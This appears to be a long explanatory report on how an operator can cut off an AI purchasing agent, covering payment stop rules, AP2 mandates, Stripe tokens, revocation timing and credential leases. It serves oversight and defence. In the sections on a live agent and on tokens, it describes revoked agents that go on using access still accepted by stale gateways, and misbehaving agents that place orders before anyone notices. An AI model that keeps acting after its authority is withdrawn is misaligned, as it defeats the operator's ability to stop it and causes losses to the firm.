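### The rules in three systems

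In the United States, Regulation E covers preauthorised transfers, recurring electronic payments that a consumer approves in advance. eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*, the official online text, gives a consumer the right to stop one by telling the bank at least three business days before the due date. The regulation defines a consumer as a natural person, according to BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)*, so the purchasing firm would have to rely on its contract with the bank.

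Banks in the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) offer two kinds of direct debit, Core and business-to-business (B2B). Customers must revoke a debit no later than the day before the agreed payment date, according to EU rules quoted in an Irish parliament (Oireachtas) record (2024). With a Core debit, they can also get the money back for eight weeks after the payment with "no questions asked", according to the European Payments Council's *The SEPA direct debit schemes ensure complete consumer protection* (2010).

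UPI AutoPay, a feature of India's instant payment system, lets people approve and cancel recurring payments in an app. The Reserve Bank of India's 2019 rules on recurring payments, which it extended to UPI in 2020, required banks to notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment. The customer could then opt out of that payment or cancel the whole mandate. A payment could still go through if the bank had already announced it and it was being processed when the customer cancelled.

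| | US preauthorised transfers | SEPA Core direct debit | UPI AutoPay (2019 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop payments | The customer, through the bank | The customer, through the bank; the payee can also withdraw a request | The customer, in the app |
| Deadline | Three business days before the due date | The end of the business day before the due date | None for later payments |
| A payment already submitted | The bank may pay it if the customer missed the deadline | The customer can refuse it before the deadline; the payee can reverse it after payment | It may go through if the bank has already announced it |
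| Refund from the bank | For unauthorised payments | Within 8 weeks for any reason, or 13 months if unauthorised | For unauthorised payments |

*SEPA direct debit*, a help page from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, describes what a payee can do about a request it has already sent. This helps the operator because a cooperative supplier can withdraw a mistaken collection even after the customer's deadline has passed.

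Firms have weaker refund rights than consumers under SEPA too. *Refunding a SEPA Direct Debit*, documentation from the banking software company Mambu, lists refunds of B2B debits only for unauthorised transactions. If the purchasing agent set up a valid B2B mandate, the firm can't reclaim a payment from its bank just because it no longer wants the goods. Meeting the deadline for stopping a payment therefore matters more for a firm than for a consumer.

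These rules may change soon. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) reports that EU negotiators published the agreed text of a new payment services regulation on 23 April 2026. The European Payments Council is also preparing the next Core rulebook, which banks are due to implement in November 2027 (*SDD Core 2026 Change Request Public Consultation Document*, 2026).

### How much a refund can recover

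Suppose an agent sets up a €40 monthly Core debit for a private customer, who notices it after six payments. The customer can reclaim payments from the last eight weeks without giving a reason, which covers one or two payments, or at most €80. If the payments were unauthorised, the customer can reclaim all six, or €240, because the limit is then 13 months.

When an agent accepts a mandate, it matters whether the customer authorised it, but most payment rules predate this question. The US rule requires a written authorisation that the consumer has signed or "similarly authenticated". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers*, the regulator's official interpretation, accepts a security code as a signature but says that only the consumer may authorise the transfer, and not, for example, a merchant acting on the consumer's behalf.

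An agent that entered a code without the customer's knowledge seems to fall on the wrong side of that line. The case is harder if the customer gave the agent the code and told it to subscribe to whatever it needed. The bank probably will not discover the problem itself. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a payee that fails to get a proper authorisation breaks the rule, but the bank that pays it does not.

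Customers may also get no warning before a payment. In the United States, the payee or the bank must give at least 10 days' written notice if the amount will differ from the previous one, which gives the customer time to stop the payment. The rule doesn't require notice when the amount stays the same, such as $40 every month.

### A debit due in two business days

Suppose a US bank customer's shopping agent signed up for a $60 monthly coffee delivery with the customer's valid authorisation. The customer cuts off the agent at 09:00 on Wednesday 9 December 2026 and finds that the next debit is due on Friday 11 December. The three-business-day deadline passed on Tuesday.

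The bank may still stop Friday's payment, so it's worth asking, but the stop-payment rule doesn't require it to. If the customer had called on Tuesday, the bank would have had to refuse the payment, and to refuse it again if the coffee company resubmitted the debit a week later.

The next payment is due on Monday 11 January 2027. Only days when the bank is open for nearly all its business count, so if it closes at weekends, the deadline to stop the payment is Wednesday 6 January. Wednesday's call is early enough, but the customer should tell the bank that the coffee company's authorisation has ended, rather than ask it to stop one payment. Once the bank knows this, it must block all future payments under that authorisation without waiting for the company to stop sending requests.

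The bank may require the customer to confirm the call in writing within 14 days, by 23 December, and to include a copy of what they sent to the coffee company. If the customer forgets, January's $60 could still leave the account even though the December call was in time.

| Payment | After the phone call alone | After the call and any written confirmation the bank requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December | The bank may pay or refuse | The bank may pay or refuse |
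| 11 January | The bank may pay if it asked for written confirmation | The bank must refuse |

Arguably, the bank must block Friday's payment too. The regulator's comment on ended authorisations covers "all future payments" and sets no notice period. But a bank could reply that this would leave the three-day rule with little effect, because any late customer could avoid it by saying the authorisation has ended instead of asking to stop a payment. The customer should still tell the bank that the authorisation has ended, but plan for the $60 to go out.

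Some banks can't block debits that arrive through a debit card network themselves. They may have another company block them, as long as the money doesn't leave the account.

A stop order keeps the $60 in the account, whereas a refund returns it later, and the lower balance might cause another payment to fail in the meantime. A refund also leaves the mandate in place, so a customer who reclaims December's payment without telling the bank that the authorisation has ended can expect another debit in January. As with a stored card, neither a stop order nor a refund cancels the contract with the coffee company.

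If Friday's payment goes through, the bank doesn't owe the customer a refund just because they changed their mind on Wednesday, though the coffee company might agree to give one. If the customer withdrew the company's authorisation on Wednesday and the company collected the money anyway, the customer has grounds to report the payment as unauthorised. In a model notice, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (2019) tells customers to report such payments within 60 days of the statement.

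If a SEPA Core debit were due on the same Friday, the customer could revoke it until the end of Thursday. A customer who missed that deadline too could still claim the money back until 5 February 2027.

### Mandates signed for an agent

In an ordinary direct debit, the bank may never learn that an agent was involved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google created, gives sellers and payment companies evidence of what a user allowed an agent to buy. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

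AP2 has a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. Both can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for purchases the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent buys something in the user's absence as follows:

1. The user approves an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate on a screen that the AI model doesn't control. Both contain the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them.
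2. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed version of each mandate.
3. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates against the user's limits and releases a payment token. The card network may check them too.
4. The merchant checks the checkout mandates and submits the payment.
5. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token is meant for this purchase.

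Ordinary software has to make these checks, even if the company uses an AI model for the rest of its work. A verifier treats any limit it doesn't recognise as a failure, so an old system can't ignore a new kind of limit.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an open payment mandate can name the permitted payees, set a maximum for each payment, and cap the total. It can also allow repeated payments, for instance monthly, and limit their number. An expiry time is optional, but the documentation recommends the shortest one that lets the agent finish its task. The mandates in its examples last one hour.

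Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $200 a month with one supplier, for at most 12 payments and $1,000 in total. The user cuts off the agent after three payments that add up to $450. If nobody enforces the revocation, the agent can still spend

min(9 × $200, $1,000 − $450) = $550.

Without the cap on the total, the agent could spend $1,800. If the mandate also had no maximum number of payments and no expiry, the agent could keep spending $200 a month indefinitely. The cap works only if the verifier keeps a running total of earlier payments, because the mandate doesn't change when the agent uses it.

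### Revoking an AP2 mandate

AP2 leaves revocation mostly to the companies that implement it. A verifier must validate the chain of signed mandates under a separate draft specification, then check that the agent hasn't altered any values the user fixed and has stayed within each limit. AP2's own steps don't include checking whether the user has revoked the mandate.

AP2's documentation recommends that the shopping agent provide a way to manage active mandates. This is convenient for a user who has changed their mind, but it's a poor arrangement when the agent has stopped following instructions, because the user would be relying on that agent's software to withdraw its own authority. Elsewhere, AP2 tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. A separate wallet or banking app might be a better place to cancel mandates, but that is outside the specification's scope.

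An implementer can add a validity check to an AP2 mandate. AP2 allows a mandate to include any field from the credential format it uses, and that format has an optional status field that can specify where verifiers can check whether a credential is still valid. The check would work only if every credential provider that might receive the mandate looked up the status before releasing a token.

The operator may be able to stop purchases more quickly by turning off signing. An open mandate is useless without the agent's private key, and AP2 suggests keeping that key in ordinary software that checks each closed mandate before signing it. If the operator controls that software and turns off signing at 09:00, the agent can't authorise any more purchases unless it has its own copy of the key. This doesn't affect closed mandates that the agent signed at 08:59.

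The *Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticizes AP2's earlier version 0.1 more strongly. It argues that an operator could remove an agent only by updating a list of approved agents at every payment processor. BIAN was promoting its own additional layer for AP2, and version 0.2 has since added the signed limits described above. But the new version still lets verifiers trust the company that provides an agent instead of a credential that belongs to the user. Dropping such a company from a verifier's list is too drastic a way to stop one agent, because it would block all of the company's customers.

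### A token for one seller

Stripe's Shared Payment Token, which lets one seller charge a customer's stored payment method, has a clearer revocation procedure, partly because one company issues the token and processes the payment. Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* requires a currency and a maximum amount, but an expiry time is optional. Stripe's example token has a $10 limit and lasts 24 hours.

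| | AP2 open payment mandate | Stripe Shared Payment Token |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Optional | Optional |
| Amount | Optional limits on each payment, the total and the number of payments | A required maximum |
| Seller | Optional list of permitted payees | One seller |
| Revocation | Left mostly to the implementer | The agent's software can revoke the token at any time |
| Who checks when the agent pays | The credential provider, the card network if involved, and the merchant's processor | Stripe |

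When the agent's software revokes a token, Stripe notifies both the agent and the seller, according to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*. The revocation works even if the seller ignores the message, because Stripe itself enforces the revocation.

Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* describes a record that an operator can look up to see when and why a token stopped working, and how much money the seller has already taken. The possible reasons are that the seller used up the limit, the token expired, the seller resolved it, or the agent's side revoked it.

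Deleting an agent's Stripe API key stops it from creating new payment tokens but doesn't cancel the tokens that sellers already hold. Revoking those tokens presumably requires an API key too, so an operator who deletes the agent's key first may have to find another one, and sellers can go on using the tokens in the meantime.

Recurring payments could make tokens last longer. A pre-release version of Stripe's software library includes a setting that resets a token's amount limit at a regular interval. With a monthly reset and no expiry, a token with a $50 limit could cost the operator up to $600 a year, and the limit would no longer cap the total loss.

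Revoking the token also doesn't stop a seller from using another payment method. Lago's billing software, for instance, uses a Stripe token only if the customer has no other payment method on file. If the firm once gave the seller a card, the software charges that card even if the token has been revoked.

### Payments approved before the revocation

All these controls work best before anyone approves the payment. A card payment usually goes through three stages, which can be days apart.

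| Stage | What happens | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The card issuer approves the payment and sets the money aside | Before this stage, revoke the token or close the card |
| Capture | The seller claims the money, often when it ships the goods | Before this stage, ask the seller to cancel the order and release the money |
| Settlement | The money moves from the issuer to the seller's bank | Ask the seller for a refund, or dispute the payment |

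Suppose the purchasing agent orders $900 of valves at 08:50 on Monday, and the card issuer authorises the payment within seconds. The operator revokes the agent's payment token at 09:00. On Thursday the supplier ships the valves and captures the $900, which reaches the supplier's bank on Friday. The money leaves the firm four days after the revocation, even though the agent made no new payments in that time.

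Stripe's documentation doesn't specify what happens to a payment that the seller created before the revocation but hasn't yet captured. After the expiry time, a seller can't confirm a payment, which is the step that normally leads to authorisation. The amount limit applies to what the seller captures. An operator should therefore assume that an authorised payment may still complete, even if a record shows that the seller has captured nothing.

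PayPal documents a similar product that lets one company grant another the use of a customer's payment method. When the first company revokes the grant, PayPal deletes the other company's copy of the payment method, and any new payment attempt fails with an error. Transactions already in progress go through normally.

This rule protects sellers. Without it, a supplier could ship $900 of valves because the issuer approved the payment, and the buyer could withdraw the money while the lorry was on the road. Suppliers would then probably wait for settlement before shipping. Under the rule, the operator of a misbehaving agent bears the loss, and the agent can place many orders in the ten minutes before anyone notices. A low limit on each token reduces that loss while still protecting the seller.

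AP2 has the same gap, and it can be longer. The credential provider checks the mandates before it releases a payment token, so that check can't catch a later revocation. AP2 allows providers to invalidate tokens they have already issued, as a defence against an agent that spends the same mandate twice, but doesn't require them to. A closed payment mandate can also name a later payment date. If the agent signs one at 08:59 on Monday for payment on Friday, somebody has to check again on Friday or cancel the payment before then.

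Bank debits have a gap between the payee's request and the day of payment, but here the payer has more power. A SEPA customer can revoke a debit until the deadline, even if the payee has already submitted it. With a Core debit, the payer can also claim a refund for eight weeks after the payment, so the payee can't treat the money as final when it arrives.

At 09:00, the operator should therefore check the account's pending payments as well as its mandates and tokens. Most banks list card authorisations separately from completed payments. The operator can first call the sellers with pending authorisations, starting with any about to ship, since a seller can cancel an order far more easily before capturing the money.

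## Measuring how long revocation takes

By 09:30, the purchasing agent's operator may have confirmations from the API provider, the mail company and the bank. Each confirmation shows when the company processed the request, which may be well before the agent lost its access. Companies also start and stop timing at different points, so 2 seconds and 38 seconds can both be correct figures for the same revocation.

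### When to start and stop the clock

Suppose several gateways check one of the agent's credentials. The times below are invented.

| Clock reading | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Someone at the firm decides that the agent must lose its access | 08:52:00 |
| Order | The operator submits the revocation | 09:00:00 |
| Record at the issuer | The issuer marks the credential as invalid | 09:00:02 |
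| Message received | The revocation reaches the last system that passes it to the gateways | 09:00:05 |
| Last accepted request | A gateway accepts the credential for the last time | 09:00:38 |
| Verifier enforcing | The last gateway starts refusing the credential | 09:00:40 |
| Last effect | The work started by the last accepted request changes something | 09:03:10 |

The revocation latency, measured from the order to the last accepted request, is 38 seconds. The issuer could truthfully report 2 seconds, the time it took to update its own records. A success reply can come even earlier, because the IETF draft on global token revocation allows a server to reply before it has finished. The agent kept its access for 8 minutes and 38 seconds after the firm decided to stop it, but tests of the issuer's systems would not measure the first eight minutes, which passed before the order.

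The last effect can come much later than the last accepted request. If the agent ordered pumps at 09:00:38, they may not arrive until Thursday. Revocation latency doesn't include this delay, so a firm worried about money or goods should record both times.

The readings also come from machines at several companies, whose clocks may disagree. If a supplier's clock runs 30 seconds slow, its log will show a request from 09:00:20 as arriving at 08:59:50, before the revocation order. Timing both the order and the last accepted request on one machine avoids this problem.

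### Testing with a revoked credential

An operator can measure the delay by revoking a test credential and continuing to use it. The test needs an account that belongs to the firm and a request that does no harm:

1. Create two credentials of the type the agent uses, one to revoke and one to keep as a control.
2. Send the same request with each credential at regular intervals, and check that both work.
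3. Revoke the test credential and note the time.
4. Keep sending requests with both credentials, and record every reply.
5. Continue well past the last accepted request, then repeat the test at other times and from other places.

The control credential shows whether the service is working normally. If both credentials fail at 09:03, the service probably has a fault or is limiting the number of requests, so the failures are not evidence of revocation.

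The interval between requests limits the precision of the result. With one request every 10 seconds, the test can't distinguish a delay of 1 second from one of 9 seconds. More frequent requests improve the precision, but they can change the result. If a gateway caches the issuer's replies, a busy credential will usually have a recent "valid" reply in the cache when the operator revokes it, while an idle one may have none. In that case, the gateway would check the idle credential with the issuer and reject it immediately. Testing one busy and one idle credential would show the difference.

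The test should also include each kind of action that matters. A mail service may check tokens differently for reading and sending, so a test that only reads mail could give the wrong delay for sending it.

### Why the longest delay matters more than the average

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's certificate before carrying out its request. In one test, the program checked for new revocations every 5 seconds. After a revocation, it took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2 seconds, to start refusing every request.

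These results are close to what arithmetic predicts. A revocation at a random moment comes an average of 2.5 seconds before the next check and 5 seconds at most, and the network adds a short delay. If the agent sends 100 requests a second, the program could accept about 260 of them after the revocation on average and 520 at most.

With more gateways, the average becomes even less useful, because the agent keeps some access until the last gateway has checked. Suppose *n* gateways each check every *P* seconds, at times unrelated to one another. Ignoring network delays, the expected time until all of them know is

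*nP* / (*n* + 1).

For ten gateways that check every 5 seconds, this comes to about 4.5 seconds, although the average delay at each gateway is still 2.5.

Delegation makes the results vary more between tests. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates a user who delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. Each message takes 10 ticks (the simulation's unit of time) to arrive, and the agents keep working while a revocation spreads. If the revocation moves down one level at a time, it reaches C after 30 ticks. An agent that acts in half of all ticks would perform about 15 operations in that time, unless it used up its allowance first. The number of operations differed between runs, partly because the agents used up their allowances at different points as the revocation spread.

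A handful of tests gives a poor estimate of the worst case. If *k* tests are independent and run under the same conditions, the chance that the longest result is at least as long as 95% of all revocations is 1 − 0.95*ᵏ*. This is about 14% for three tests and 40% for ten, and it takes 59 tests to reach a 95% chance. Even then, one revocation in twenty could take longer than any the operator has measured, so it's worth publishing every result and not only the average.

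### Why silence does not prove that access has ended

Suppose one of a provider's 200 servers still accepts a revoked key, and each test request goes to a random server. The chance that 300 requests in a row miss that server is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. To reduce the chance to 1%, the operator would have to send about 919 requests, which takes nearly four minutes at four a second.

Sending more requests won't detect a server that is offline during the test and returns later with old records, or access that doesn't use the tested credential. If the purchasing agent's nightly job runs at 02:00, the firm's logs could show no activity for 17 hours after the revocation order, and the job would still start on time.

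If the agent itself stops sending requests, that is even weaker evidence that revocation has taken effect, because the agent may have finished its task or given up. A test program, by contrast, keeps sending requests until the operator stops it.

### Six stages between the issuer and the effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu et al., 2026), a paper on gateways that kept accepting revoked calls, divides revocation into six stages.

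| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed message in a queue that survives a restart |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the message, or collected and acknowledged it by polling |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the message |
| C4 | Every gateway has stored an instruction to refuse the credential and issued a receipt |
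| C5 | Nothing that the gateways control has taken effect under the revoked authority during a set period |

Revocation is complete only if C0 holds and every gateway has reached C4 and C5. C1, C2 and C3 are signs of progress. Zhu and Wang's protocol also accounts for queued work and messages in transit, while C5 relies on watching for effects over a limited period.

Liu and colleagues tested the stages on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud, eight of which were gateways. The others included Keycloak, the open-source login server, and two receivers, A and B, each of which passed revocations to four gateways. Other machines stored files and database records, so the researchers could count what the agent's calls had changed without relying on the gateways' replies. All the clocks had to stay within 10 milliseconds of one another.

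In each round, the researchers ended a login session in Keycloak and then sent 225 calls through the gateways. Each call that a gateway accepted would create a file or add a database record. To create the fault, the researchers used a firewall rule on receiver B that blocked only its messages to its four gateways. Keycloak could still reach the receiver, and calls could still reach the gateways.

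| Condition | Calls accepted in each round | Changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | 0 of 225 | 0 |
| Receiver B cannot reach its gateways | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| Connection restored | 0 of 225 | 0 |

In every round with the fault, receiver B acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways never got the message and accepted every call they received. The acknowledgement indicated to Keycloak that delivery had succeeded, so nothing prompted it to resend the message. In a live system, such a fault could keep a revoked agent connected until somebody fixed the fault or the agent's authority expired.

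The results were the same in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 more on a separate set of 16 machines. This is strong evidence that the gap can exist, but it doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers caused the fault themselves. The layout also fixed the share of accepted calls in advance. Calls went to the gateways in rotation, so the four gateways behind receiver B always got 112 of the 225. If receiver B had served only two gateways, the share would have been about a quarter.

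The experiment also counts calls and changes, not seconds, so it can't show how long a typical revocation takes. It used one cloud region and a Keycloak feature that is still experimental. A smaller test with different gateway software, on a single machine, produced the same kind of failure. The file gateway missed the revocation and accepted all 112 calls, while the database gateway refused all 113.

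### What a live agent did after revocation

The calls in those tests were fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues also tested an AI agent that chose its own calls. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. The researchers revoked the agent's access after its first tool call, and it could then retry, try another tool or stop.

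When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls in 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused all of them, and nothing changed. When the revocation reached a receiver but not the gateway that needed it, the agent made 344 more calls in 18 of the 20 runs. The gateways accepted all 344, which made 145 changes to files and records.

The gap between 31 and 344 calls partly reflects the agent's behaviour, because an agent whose calls are refused may soon give up. The difference between 0 and 145 changes is more useful because it shows that the agent used the access it still had. But the agent completed the task correctly in only 4 of the 60 runs, so a more capable agent might make more changes, or finish sooner and make fewer.

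In two of the runs with the fault, the agent stopped after its first call, even though the gateways would have accepted more. An operator who looked only for later activity would have found none, just as after a successful revocation.

### Why delivery records cannot prove completion

Liu and colleagues also prove that no system can reliably certify completion from records that end at C3. Two revocations can have identical records up to that stage even if every gateway enforces the first, while one gateway misses the second and accepts a call. A system that uses only the delivery records must report the same result for both, so it either wrongly certifies the second or fails to certify the first.

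More detailed delivery records wouldn't help, because the difference arises after delivery. The proof allows two exceptions. A system could certify completion if messages were guaranteed to reach the gateways within a certain time, or if gateways without current information were guaranteed to refuse requests. The program described in *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses the second design. In 1,000 test cases where it lost contact with the revocation service, it refused requests once its stored information expired.

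Without such a guarantee, the operator needs receipts from the gateways and a separate record of what changed. Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that combines them. Before the test, the operator fixes the list of gateways, the expected calls and the length of the observation period. The program won't report completion before the period ends. If it finds an accepted call, the violation still counts even if the gateway sends a receipt later.

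They compared their program with simpler rules on eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. The program was right in all eight, while a rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong in seven and a rule that accepted C4 was wrong in five. They had designed the cases to test the program, which makes its score less impressive, but the comparison shows why gateway receipts alone aren't enough. For example, a receipt can arrive after the gateway has already accepted a call.

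The program's verdict covers only the listed gateways, the expected calls and the chosen period. The verdict also relies on the evidence the operator supplies for the stages up to C2. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new calls until the receipts arrive.

Measurements should also include what a fast revocation costs. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, Liu and colleagues blocked a fifth of the paths that carried revocations. These are three of the ten methods they modelled:

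| Method | Revoked calls accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway | Loss of legitimate access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send each revocation, with a separate way to recover missed ones | 0.9 | 8 | None |
| Check a shared log at intervals | 50.5 | 6 | None |
| Ask at every request, and refuse if there is no answer | Not given | 600 | 20% |

Sending revocations with a recovery path looks best here, but when half the paths were blocked, it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, exceeding the limit of 8.1 set in advance. These results come from models of each method, not tests of real products. Even so, a provider that publishes only its revocation time could be hiding a large number of refused customers.

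### When the purchasing agent is fully cut off

For each route, the operator can add up three periods: the time to find it and order its revocation (*F*), the propagation delay (*P*), and the remaining life of anything that still works after that (*R*). The whole agent is cut off only when the slowest route ends, so the total is

max(*F* + *P* + *R*).

The table applies this to the purchasing agent, starting from the general order at 09:00. It assumes that the mail service checks one-hour tokens by itself and that the API key is one of Google's older ones.

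| Route | Time to find and order | Propagation delay | Remaining life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 7 minutes (assumed) | 23 minutes (longest in Aikido's trials) | None | 30 minutes |
| Mail connection | 5 minutes (assumed) | 10 seconds (assumed) | Up to 60 minutes (assumed token life) | 65 minutes 10 seconds |
| Subscription | 30 days (assumed) | 1 day for the bank to place a stop order (assumed) | None (assumed) | 31 days |
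| Nightly job | 45 days (assumed) | None (assumed) | Up to 10 minutes if a run has started (assumed) | 45 days 10 minutes |

The agent loses its API key at 09:30 and its mail access at 10:05, but fully cutting it off takes more than six weeks. If nobody ever finds the job or the subscription, revocation may never be complete.

These are the latest times at which each route could still work, so the last action may come earlier. If somebody finds the nightly job at 09:00 on the 45th day, it last ran at 02:00 that day, but if they find it on the first evening, it never runs after the order.

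If the mail tokens lasted 5 minutes, as Subramanian and Sengupta suggest for agents, mail access would end after about 10 minutes instead of 65. Cutting off the whole agent would still take 45 days unless the firm found the job sooner.

A route that closes sooner can do more harm than one that stays open longer. At one request a second, the agent could send about 3,900 requests to the mail service before its access ended, while the nightly job would run 45 times and the subscription would probably take one $40 payment. The operator is therefore right to deal with the mail connection first, and the firm should record a figure for each route as well as the overall total.

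The firm's statistics should also include routes that are still open. Suppose nine of ten revoked agents lost all their access within an hour, and the tenth still has a job running after 100 days. An average of the finished cases would be under an hour and would leave out the only serious failure. The firm should report the tenth case as "at least 100 days".

The firm can also have two people search separately to estimate how many routes it has missed. Suppose one finds eight routes, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, so together they have found ten. If the searches are independent and every route is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, which means about two routes are still missing. But both people will probably find the obvious routes and miss the same obscure ones, so the true number is likely to be higher.

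### What official guidance asks for

NIST's February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, the May 2026 guidance from six government agencies and Article 14 of the EU AI Act all relate to how quickly an operator can stop an agent, but none sets a maximum time.

NIST treats the revocation of agents' keys as an open question in its concept paper, but names one possible tool, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across several systems. SCIM could help an operator remove an agent's accounts at many services together, though each service would still need time to act. NIST also advises in its blog post that short-lived agents should have short-lived credentials, but doesn't specify how long the credentials should last.

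NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, offers a summary of the comments and asks for more on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper has "AI".) The project is due to produce a practical guide, which would be a good place for a standard way to measure revocation.

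The most detailed advice comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It warns that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup, an intruder can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. It recommends that organisations:

- check identity and permission at every request, through a central system;
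- set an expiry time on any authority that one agent passes to another, and record who granted it;
- use credentials that expire when the job is complete;
- compare the list of registered agents with the agents that are actually running, at regular intervals.

The guidance also tells organisations to revoke extra privileges "immediately when finished". The aim is sensible, but nobody can test it without knowing which timestamp it refers to. Comparing registered agents with running ones could shorten the time needed to find a forgotten agent, but the guidance leaves each organisation to decide how often to do this.

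Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. It sets no time limit, and a safe halt may reasonably take longer than an abrupt one, for instance if a machine has to finish a movement. The requirement also concerns the AI system itself, so a stop button that halts the purchasing agent's program could leave its API key, nightly job and subscription working. An agent that buys spare parts may not count as high-risk in any case.

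A single maximum revocation time for all services would be hard to justify, because five extra minutes of access to a payment account could do far more harm than five extra minutes of access to a map. Regulators could instead require providers to publish their own maximum for each type of credential, measured from the customer's order to revoke to the last accepted request, and the number of tests it is based on. Until regulators do, a firm can ask for those figures in its contracts.

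## Credentials that expire unless they are renewed

A revocation works only once it reaches every verifier, and the purchasing agent's operator controls very few of them. The firm can instead give the agent credentials that expire every few minutes unless somebody renews them. To stop the agent, the operator stops renewing them. Nobody has to tell the mail company or the supplier, because their servers already check when each credential expires.

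### Leases

Computer scientists call this arrangement a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, define it as an agreement that grants certain rights over something for a set time. They were working on a problem with shared files. Workstations kept copies of files from a central server and could go on using a copy after somebody had changed the original. Checking with the server before every use would have prevented this, but it was slow.

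In their design, the server gives a workstation a lease on its copy of a file for, say, 10 seconds, and doesn't change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out and then makes the change, without needing to reach the workstation.

Andrew, another file system of the time, relied on notifications. If one failed to arrive, a workstation could use its old copy of a file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Revocation signals can also fail to arrive, as they did when Liu and colleagues cut four gateways off from their receiver.

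Gray and Cheriton also calculated that short leases would add little traffic. A 10-second lease would remove about 90% of the checking traffic for files that only one workstation used, and total traffic at the server would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended.

Leases depend on clocks. A workstation with a slow clock may keep using a lease that has already expired at the server. For an agent's token, the verifier's clock matters most, and a verifier whose clock is a minute slow will accept the token for an extra minute.

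### Web certificates

Browser makers spent years trying to make revocation work before the industry turned to shorter certificate lifetimes. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which a certification authority issues and the visitor's browser verifies. Authorities publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked. Many also ran online services that browsers queried about a single certificate while loading a page.

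Online revocation checks often failed even when there was no attack. A hotel's wifi, for example, may block all other traffic until the guest logs in, including the check on the login page's own certificate. Browsers ignored failed checks because requiring an answer would have prevented the guest from logging in. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, compares such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can intercept a connection can usually make the check fail too. The checks were also slow, taking nearly a second on average. Chrome's developers planned to drop them for most certificates and send browsers a list of the important revocations instead.

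In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose websites' private keys without leaving a trace. Updating the software didn't help a site whose key had already been stolen because, as Netcraft pointed out, an impostor could keep using the old certificate until the site revoked it. Revocations peaked at 3,900 an hour on the day of the announcement, only three or four times the average rate on a typical Monday.

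*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) studied the million most popular websites and found that the vast majority of vulnerable certificates had not been replaced. Many administrators who did get a new certificate left the old one valid, according to Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that 8% of the certificates in use on websites had been revoked.

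Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, had the opposite problem in 2020, when it wanted to revoke certificates whose owners weren't ready. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) describes a fault in the software that checks whether a domain's owner allows Let's Encrypt to issue certificates for it. Staff confirmed the fault at 03:08 on 29 February and stopped issuing certificates at 03:10. But the fault affected about 3 million existing certificates, and industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke them by 5 March.

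Owners replaced 1.7 million of the 3 million certificates in under 48 hours. Let's Encrypt expected more than a million to remain unreplaced at the deadline, and decided not to revoke those because that could have broken many websites. This seems reasonable, since when staff found the fault, only 445 of the 3 million were for domains whose owners had prohibited Let's Encrypt from issuing certificates. It also mattered that the remaining certificates would expire within 90 days anyway.

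The CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted in 2023 to make online revocation checks optional and revocation lists compulsory, according to Feisty Duck. Let's Encrypt said in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would switch off its online checks on 6 August 2025.

Members of the CA/Browser Forum voted in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) to shorten certificates' lifetimes in stages. The ballot argues that revocation depends on several parties acting in time, which they often don't, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 certificate authorities voted in favour, and five other authorities abstained.

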